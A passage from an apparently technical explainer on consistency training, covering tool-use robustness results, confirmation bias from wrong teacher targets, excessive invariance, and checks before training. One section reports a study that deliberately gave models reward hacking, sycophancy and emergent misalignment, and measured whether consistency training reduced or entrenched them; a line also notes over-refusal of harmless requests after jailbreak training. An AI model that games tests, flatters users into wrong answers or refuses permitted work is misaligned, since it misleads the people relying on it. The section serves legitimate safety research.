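| Ordinary, neutral names | 70.7 | 49.5 | 84.6 | 73.4 |
| Altered interfaces, neutral names | 74.0 | 54.2 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Altered interfaces and consistency terms | 74.9 | 56.1 | 85.0 | 80.7 |

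The complete method improved the smaller model by 15.5 points under new alterations, and the consistency terms account for 1.9 of those points. On the larger model, they account for 1.0 of 4.3 points. In these runs, the consistency terms contributed to the gain, but most of it came without them.

The terms helped most clearly when the agent had to notice a stated cost or speed. In those cases they added 2.1 or 2.7 points on the smaller model, depending on whether the request asked for the better tool. They made little difference on the alterations used in training. This pattern is the reverse of PPCL's and more encouraging, because the reason to add the extra loss is to help with new alterations.

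The effect of the consistency terms also depended on the training data. With twins, they added about two points of accuracy on the requests for a cheaper or faster tool. They added 0.6 points with reordered tools alone, and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points with a single added tool. Removing the twins lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, nearly three times as much as removing the consistency terms. An engineer with limited time should probably design better alterations before adding consistency terms.

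Other tests were less favourable. RoTBench corrupts the names of tools and parameters. With neutral names, the larger model scored 49.0% on RoTBench's corrupted levels after training on altered interfaces, but 39.7% when the consistency terms were added. The smaller model scored 36.3% both ways. CIPR also made the larger model more likely than ordinary training did to describe the tools and stop without calling one. Outputs that match because neither calls a tool satisfy part of the consistency loss, which is a mild version of the collapse described earlier. Each configuration was trained only once, and the reported error margins reflect only the choice of test questions, so gains of one or two points could come from chance differences in training.

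#### A case with a frozen teacher

A separate experiment used the released AgentLM-7B model as a frozen teacher for a copy of itself. The task was WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent acts through `search` and `click`. The teacher saw these original action names, and the student learned to match the teacher when the actions had neutral names. The rescoring term used the student's own current output as its reference and added a second set of neutral names.

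Before training, renaming the actions `find` and `press` cut the model's reward from 78.9 to 5.5. The trained student scored 76.0 with the new names. Matching a frozen copy can therefore work with renamed actions, but there was no run without the rescoring term. When the names were swapped, so that each suggested the other action, both models scored zero.

### When the second forward pass pays

A backward pass takes roughly twice as much compute as a forward pass. The teacher needs only a forward pass, so it adds about a third to the compute of an ordinary training step. If the teacher is frozen, its outputs can be stored, so it only has to run once on each clean input. In reinforcement learning, generating answers usually takes far more compute than scoring them, so a term that only rescores existing answers adds little. PIRL's adversary adds much more, because each step of its search requires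 new answers.

Without labels or a way to check answers, the teacher's pass is worth the compute as long as its predictions on clean inputs are good, because they are the only available target. With labels, it takes less compute to start by making the training data more varied. In the thesis, accuracy and robustness rose with the number of training templates, though each new template added less than the last.

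The consistency loss is worth adding if a model trained with it does better than one trained without it on kinds of alteration that neither saw in training, by more than the variation between repeated runs. The run without the loss should use the same altered inputs and labels, and use the computation it saves for more training steps or more varied data. CIPR comes closest to meeting this standard, but it relies on single runs and did worse on RoTBench, so the question remains open.

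None of these controlled comparisons isolates the effect of a frozen teacher. The closest evidence is still the 2017 speech experiment by Li, Seltzer and colleagues. In that experiment, a student trained to match a frozen teacher beat a network trained on transcribed noisy speech, but the student also started from better weights.

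## When the clean prediction is the wrong target

The consistency loss uses the teacher's output on a clean input as the target for every corrupted version of that input. This target is wrong if the teacher gets the clean input wrong or if the corruption changes the right answer. In both cases, the loss can fall normally while the student learns the wrong answer.

### How a student copies an error

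Suppose the teacher mistakes a clean picture of a white fox for a dog and outputs (0.05, 0.94, 0.01) for fox, dog and truck. On a blurred version, the student outputs (0.50, 0.45, 0.05), which happens to favour the right answer. The forward gradient is +0.45 on the fox logit and −0.49 on the dog logit, so descent lowers fox and raises dog, moving the student away from the right answer and toward the teacher's mistake.

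The student is more likely to learn the teacher's systematic errors than its scattered ones. Suppose 100 fox pictures look the same once blurred, and the teacher confidently answers "fox" for 90 of them and "dog" for 10. The best forward-KL student averages these targets, giving "fox" a probability of about 90%, so its top answer is "fox" for all 100. But if the teacher calls every white fox a dog, and the coat colour is still visible after blurring, all the targets for white foxes agree and the student learns the error.

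A similar problem arises in pseudo-labelling, where a network predicts labels for unlabelled pictures and then trains on them. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) define confirmation bias as overfitting to the incorrect predictions. They updated the predicted labels after every epoch, so a wrong prediction became a target, and training on it made the network more certain of the mistake. The table gives percentage error rates on CIFAR-10.

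| Training | 500 true labels | 4,000 true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.44 | 11.40 |
| At least 16 labelled pictures in each batch of 100 | 35.08 | 10.90 |
| Mixup | 32.10 | 7.16 |
| Both | 13.68 | 6.90 |

Mixup blends two pictures and their labels in the same proportions, so the network rarely trains on a completely certain target. Both remedies helped most when true labels were scarce. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) also reports that confirmation bias gets worse with fewer labels and depends on how accurate the predicted labels are early in training.

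A frozen teacher breaks this feedback loop, but its errors are never corrected. The accuracy of early predictions matters a great deal in pseudo-labelling, and a frozen teacher's predictions never improve after the start of training. Adding true labels to every batch is also not an option when training without labels.

### What thresholds and filters miss

A confidence threshold removes many wrong targets if the teacher's confidence tracks its accuracy. Suppose a teacher is right on 9,000 of 10,000 clean pictures. It gives its top class a probability above 0.8 on 8,000 of them and is right on 7,680 of those. A threshold of 0.8 discards 680 of the 1,000 errors and raises the accuracy of the targets from 90% to 96%.

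The 320 remaining errors are the ones the teacher makes with the highest confidence. They include the white fox, for which it assigns "dog" a probability of 0.94. The threshold also discards 1,320 correct targets, probably for the harder pictures, where the student most needs training.

Thresholds can become less effective if the teacher changes during training. The networks of Arazo and colleagues grew more certain of their wrong predictions, so an error that fell below the threshold in the first epoch could pass it later. With a frozen teacher, each clean input either passes or fails throughout training.

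Filters that check the answer itself can catch confident errors, but only if someone knows what to look for. Irpan and colleagues could discard harmful answers because they knew the right response was a refusal. When no such test exists, an engineer can keep only the answers that the model repeats when the prompt is reworded or reformatted. This removes guesses but keeps any mistake the model makes every time.

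### Consistency training on misaligned models

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani of the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models a fault and then applied consistency training. They fine-tuned seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to produce 108 faulty versions, each with one of four faults:

- *Reward hacking.* The model exploits flaws in the scoring of a task, for example by writing code that only returns the answers the tests expect.
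- *Emergent misalignment.* After training on risky financial advice, the model also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects.
- *Spurious correlation.* The model rates a restaurant review as positive because it mentions the ambiance.
- *Sycophancy.* The model confirms a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors.

Two of their seven methods, answer matching and activation matching, compare a clean prompt with an altered one. The other five have the model write answers to new prompts and then fine-tune it on them. These label-generating methods differ in how they choose or change the answers:

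- *Self-confidence* picks the most probable of three sampled answers.
- *Diverse decoding* generates three answers by different procedures and lets a separate ranking model choose.
- *Multi-view consistency* keeps an answer only if it agrees with the model's answer in at least one other format.
- *Self-refinement* asks the model to improve its draft.
- *Self-rewarding* puts the model's own score in front of its answer.

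The table covers models with up to 20 billion parameters. It gives the share of runs in which the fault became less common, followed by the average change in percentage points.

| Fault | Activation matching | Answer matching | Five label-generating methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 100% (−55.2) | 95% (−48.5) | 58% (−9.1) |
| Emergent misalignment | 95% (−17.2) | 95% (−17.5) | 61% (−1.8) |
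| Spurious correlation | 30% (+9.5) | 70% (−13.2) | 46% (−0.3) |
| Sycophancy | 10% (+18.8) | 35% (+10.0) | 24% (+4.2) |

Reward hacking and emergent misalignment fell in almost every run with the two matching methods. Both fell much less with the label-generating methods. Of these, diverse decoding lowered reward hacking by 27.7 points and self-refinement by 11.6, while the other three lowered it by less than 3.

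Sycophancy rose on average under six of the seven methods, all except diverse decoding. The evidence is clearest for activation matching and self-confidence. Under answer matching, sycophancy fell in 7 of 20 runs, which could easily happen by chance if the method had no effect. The share of runs in which sycophancy fell also slightly overstates the evidence for a rise, because runs with no change are counted as runs without a reduction.

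The pattern did not hold for the largest models. Africa and Mani tested only the label-generating methods on the two 70-billion-parameter models, with one run for each combination. Reward hacking rose by an average of 23 points and fell in none of the ten runs, while emergent misalignment fell in all ten. Africa and Mani suggest that larger models exploit tasks more coherently, but ten runs can't establish the cause.

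Reducing one fault didn't make the models safer in general. On StrongREJECT, a test of compliance with harmful requests, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. The main text treats higher scores as more compliance, but an appendix passage describes the same rise as an improvement in safety.

#### How the matching methods worked

The main text and the appendix describe answer matching differently. According to the main text, it trains on sampled answers, as Chua and colleagues did. The appendix instead describes one forward pass on each prompt and a loss equivalent to forward KL with a stop-gradient.

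In both answer matching and activation matching, the two passes appear to use the model's current weights, so the teacher changes as the model trains rather than staying frozen. The results therefore don't directly show what would happen with a frozen teacher.

The loss covers the ending that both texts share, but the example prompts have almost no ending in common. In the sycophancy example, the clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, while the altered prompt gives the user's wrong answer with some reasoning and asks whether it is right. The appendix doesn't say whether an answer follows each prompt. If the program lined the prompts up from the end, it compared predictions for unrelated words, which could damage the model.

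Some results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, suggest such damage. In one appendix table, models average 28% after activation matching and 26% after answer matching, compared with about 52% for the label-generating methods. A second table, arranged by model, is hard to reconcile with these figures, so the size of the loss is uncertain. If the low scores are right, reward hacking may have fallen partly because the models had become worse at the tasks in general.

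#### Selecting answers or training on them

Africa and Mani derive a condition under which choosing among several answers makes a fault more common. Let $S$ be an answer's score, such as its average log-probability, and let

$$\eta(s) = P(\text{answer is misaligned} \mid S = s)$$

The method draws $k$ independent answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, $S_{\max}$. All $k$ scores must be at most $t$ for the highest to be at most $t$, so

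$$P(S_{\max} \le t) = P(S \le t)^k$$

This probability shrinks as $k$ grows, so the winning score tends to rise. The selected answer is misaligned with probability $\mathbb{E}[\eta(S_{\max})]$. Selection therefore makes misalignment more common if $\eta$ rises with the score and less common if $\eta$ falls, and a larger $k$ strengthens either effect.

For example, suppose half of a model's answers score high and the rest score low, and that 60% of the high-scoring answers and 40% of the low-scoring ones are misaligned. A single answer is misaligned half the time. If we select the highest-scoring of three answers, at least one scores high 87.5% of the time, so the selected answer is misaligned with probability $0.875 \times 0.6 + 0.125 \times 0.4 = 0.575$.

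The result applies only when a method picks the top-scoring answer from independent samples. Of the seven methods as Africa and Mani implemented them, only self-confidence does this. Diverse decoding draws its candidates from different procedures, and self-rewarding generates a single answer. The other methods filter, rewrite or match outputs.

Selection also seems to explain little of what happened. In most cases, the share of misaligned answers varied by less than 10 points between low and high scores. Generating a single answer, which leaves nothing to select, often worked as well as choosing from several. In one experiment on reward hacking, self-rewarding lowered the fault by 22.0% with one candidate and by nothing with eight. For self-confidence the reduction was 17.1% with one candidate and 19.5% with four, the best of the numbers tried. (The paper's units are unclear here. A related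 experiment reports a drop of 39% from a baseline of 22.8%, which is impossible in percentage points, so these changes may be relative.)

The most informative comparison is greedy self-training, in which the model trains on its single most likely answer to each prompt, without scoring, selection or filtering. Over 20 runs per fault, reward hacking fell in 70% of runs, by an average of 7.1 points, and emergent misalignment fell in 80%, by 0.8 points. So training on self-generated answers can produce much of the reduction by itself, although diverse decoding lowered reward hacking considerably more.

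This may be another case of scattered errors cancelling out. If a model hacks a task in many different ways, its most likely answer may not be a hack, in which case training on that answer makes hacking rarer. Africa and Mani found that reward-hacking answers varied widely, while sycophantic ones followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise. They don't claim a complete causal explanation.

Greedy self-training doesn't explain the rise in sycophancy, since it changed the average by only −0.7 points. Multi-view consistency increased sycophancy by 7.2 points more than greedy self-training did on the same models. Both methods generate answers greedily, so the filter is a likely cause. A model that agrees with the user in every format passes the filter every time. The statistical evidence is weak ($p = 0.042$, uncorrected for multiple comparisons), but the result fits the earlier argument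 about filters.

Having a separate reward model choose among the answers didn't prevent the problem. Sycophancy fell in only 2 of 20 runs, though the average rise was just 1.5 points.

#### Why ordinary models can become less sycophantic

Chua et al. and Irpan et al. found that training models to match their answers to clean prompts made them less sycophantic. Africa and Mani attribute their different result to the starting models. An ordinary chat model usually answers a clean prompt well, so its answers are good targets. Africa and Mani's faulty models confirmed wrong answers 77.6% of the time on average before consistency training, so the faulty behaviour could become a target.

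A comparison of two versions of Llama-3.1-8B supports this. The label-generating methods raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the base version but lowered it by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. Fixing a systematic fault before consistency training therefore seems to matter, although the two versions differ in other ways.

The explanation fits answer matching and activation matching less well. Their clean sycophancy prompt contains no opinion from the user, so the model has nothing to agree with. If the model solves the problem correctly on that prompt, it provides a good target for the altered prompt, and matching that target should reduce sycophancy. Sycophancy may instead have risen under these two methods because of how the program aligned the prompts, or because training damaged the models.

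The source of the targets also affected reward hacking. Training on self-generated answers reduced it by 19.5%, and replacing half of those answers with ones from an unmodified model of the same size raised the reduction to 39.0%. Using answers from a 70-billion-parameter model instead shrank the reduction from 24.9% to 2.4%. The paper offers several possible reasons, including a mismatch in style between the larger and smaller models, but doesn't test them.

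### When the answer should have changed

Even a perfect teacher gives the wrong target if the corruption changes the right answer, because the teacher receives only the clean input. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 of its 784 pixels. A network that still classifies the image as a 3 is excessively invariant, meaning that it gives the same output for inputs whose right answers differ.

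Ordinary training can produce this too. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an image classifier that can run backwards, from its final values to a picture. Only some of these values, the class logits, determine the prediction. They combined the logits from one picture with the remaining values from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the first. They found a similar weakness in a standard network by using gradients to search for such pictures.

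They trace the problem partly to the usual loss on labelled data, which doesn't require a network to use every feature that distinguishes the classes. A consistency loss goes further by training the network to ignore whatever the corruption changes. If one of the corruptions turns a 3 into a 5, the loss on that pair reaches zero only when the student answers "3" for the 5.

Tramèr and colleagues explain the problem for training against adversarial changes in terms of $\varepsilon$, the limit on the size of a change. Let $\varepsilon^*$ be the size of the smallest change that turns a digit into a different one. If $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\varepsilon^*$, the model is trained to give the same answer for two different digits. A smaller $\varepsilon$ avoids this but leaves out larger changes that are harmless, such as moving the whole digit slightly to one side. No single limit separates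 changes that alter the digit's identity from those that don't, because pixel distance is a poor measure of meaning.

To measure the effect, they altered digits within such limits, mixed them with unaltered ones, and showed them all to 40 people. They then tested the networks on altered digits that people had read as a different number. The table gives the percentage of these digits on which each network agreed with the people. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

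| Permitted change | Ordinary network | Five networks trained or designed for robustness |
|---|---|---|
| A few pixels, by any amount | 80 | 27–58 |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | 33 | 0–19 |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | 51 | 8–27 |

The ordinary network did best in every row. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) had reported the same disadvantage for robust networks. When Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks against increasingly large changes, the networks' answers matched people's less and less.

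A mathematical guarantee doesn't help if it covers the wrong property. One network was proven to give the original label on at least 87% of test digits, whatever changes of up to 0.4 an attacker made. On 50 digits that one of the researchers had altered by hand within this limit, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it assumed that changes within the limit never alter the right answer.

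Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal this weakness, because a standard test set contains few digits that lie so close to another class. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data improved agreement with people, but networks trained against large changes still did worse than the ordinary network.

These experiments use simple digits and changes chosen to alter the answer. Random noise of the same size would almost never turn a 3 into a 5, so training a student only on mild noise or blur is much less risky. Replacing part of a picture or cropping it strongly is riskier, and strong crops lowered accuracy in the experiments by Li, Liang and colleagues.

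#### Text that matters

With prompts, the equivalent failure is ignoring relevant context. Suppose the clean prompt is "Can I take ibuprofen for a headache?" and the altered prompt adds "I'm 30 weeks pregnant." The teacher answers only the general question and says yes. A student trained to match that answer learns to ignore the pregnancy, which should change the advice. Responding to the wrong part of a prompt also explains why models refused some harmless requests after jailbreak training and failed tasks that required repeating a user's mistake.

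In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender. They labelled each pair according to whether the difference should affect a correct response, using rules that domain experts helped develop. Training encourages similar responses only for pairs in which the difference is irrelevant. They also point out that methods based on a clean prompt assume that such a prompt exists and that the model already responds well to it.

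One of their training losses compares next-token distributions under the two prompts, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This also penalises harmless differences, such as "she" in one response and "he" in the other. Their alternative compares the average quality of the responses, as scored by a reward model. Let $y$ and $y'$ be responses to prompts $x$ and $x'$, let $r$ be the reward, and let $\tau$ swap the words that refer to race or gender. The loss is

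$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}[r(x,\tau(y'))]\big)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathbb{E}[r(x',y')] - \mathbb{E}[r(x',\tau(y))]\big)^2$$

Each bracket scores both sets of responses under the same prompt, which matters because a reward model may score the same advice differently for a man and a woman. But equal average scores don't guarantee equal advice, since different recommendations can earn the same reward.

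Demir and colleagues report that their methods reduced differences between groups while preserving quality, and that the models still adapted their responses when the information was relevant. They trained with a reward model rather than a frozen copy, but the labelled pairs would be just as useful for the frozen-copy method.

A frozen teacher can also provide targets when the context should affect the answer. The engineer gives both networks the full prompt about pregnancy, which preserves the student's response to it, just as including clean inputs preserves its behaviour on those inputs. This works only if the original model answers the full prompt well.

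### Checks before training

The method needs no labels for training, but an engineer still needs some to check the targets. If the frozen copy classifies 90% of a random sample of 400 clean inputs correctly, the margin of error is about three points. Overall accuracy can still hide a systematic error. If white foxes make up 1% of the pictures, misclassifying all of them lowers accuracy by only one point. The sample should therefore include enough examples of each important group, including rare ones.

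The teacher's confident predictions need a separate check because a confidence threshold won't filter out the wrong ones. If reviewers find no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen confident predictions, the error rate among all confident predictions is probably below 1%. For a language model, the engineer can also ask the same question in several wordings and look for mistakes that persist. Africa and Mani recommend fixing faults such as sycophancy before consistency training and testing for them again afterwards.

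People should also review the corrupted inputs without seeing the originals, since knowing the original can make an unreadable picture seem clear. They should have a "can't tell" option, to separate corruptions that destroy the answer from those that change it. A useful model is the study by Tramèr and colleagues, in which half of the digits shown to each person were unaltered, and a digit's label counted as changed only if at least 70% of reviewers agreed on a new one.

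The review should cover each type and strength of corruption, with extra attention to the most extreme examples. If training searches for harmful changes, reviewers should also try to create label-changing examples by hand. Tramèr and colleagues, altering each pixel by at most 0.4, changed people's answers on 37% of digits with an automatic search and on 88% by hand.

The last check uses pairs of similar inputs with different right answers, such as the 3 and the 5 or the two questions about ibuprofen. A stability test can't detect excessive invariance, because a network that always gives the same answer passes it. That network would get at most one answer right in each pair. The engineer should test the original model on these pairs before training, since a teacher that can't tell the inputs apart can't provide correct targets for both. Testing the student on the same pairs after training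 shows whether it has learned to ignore differences that the original model recognised.
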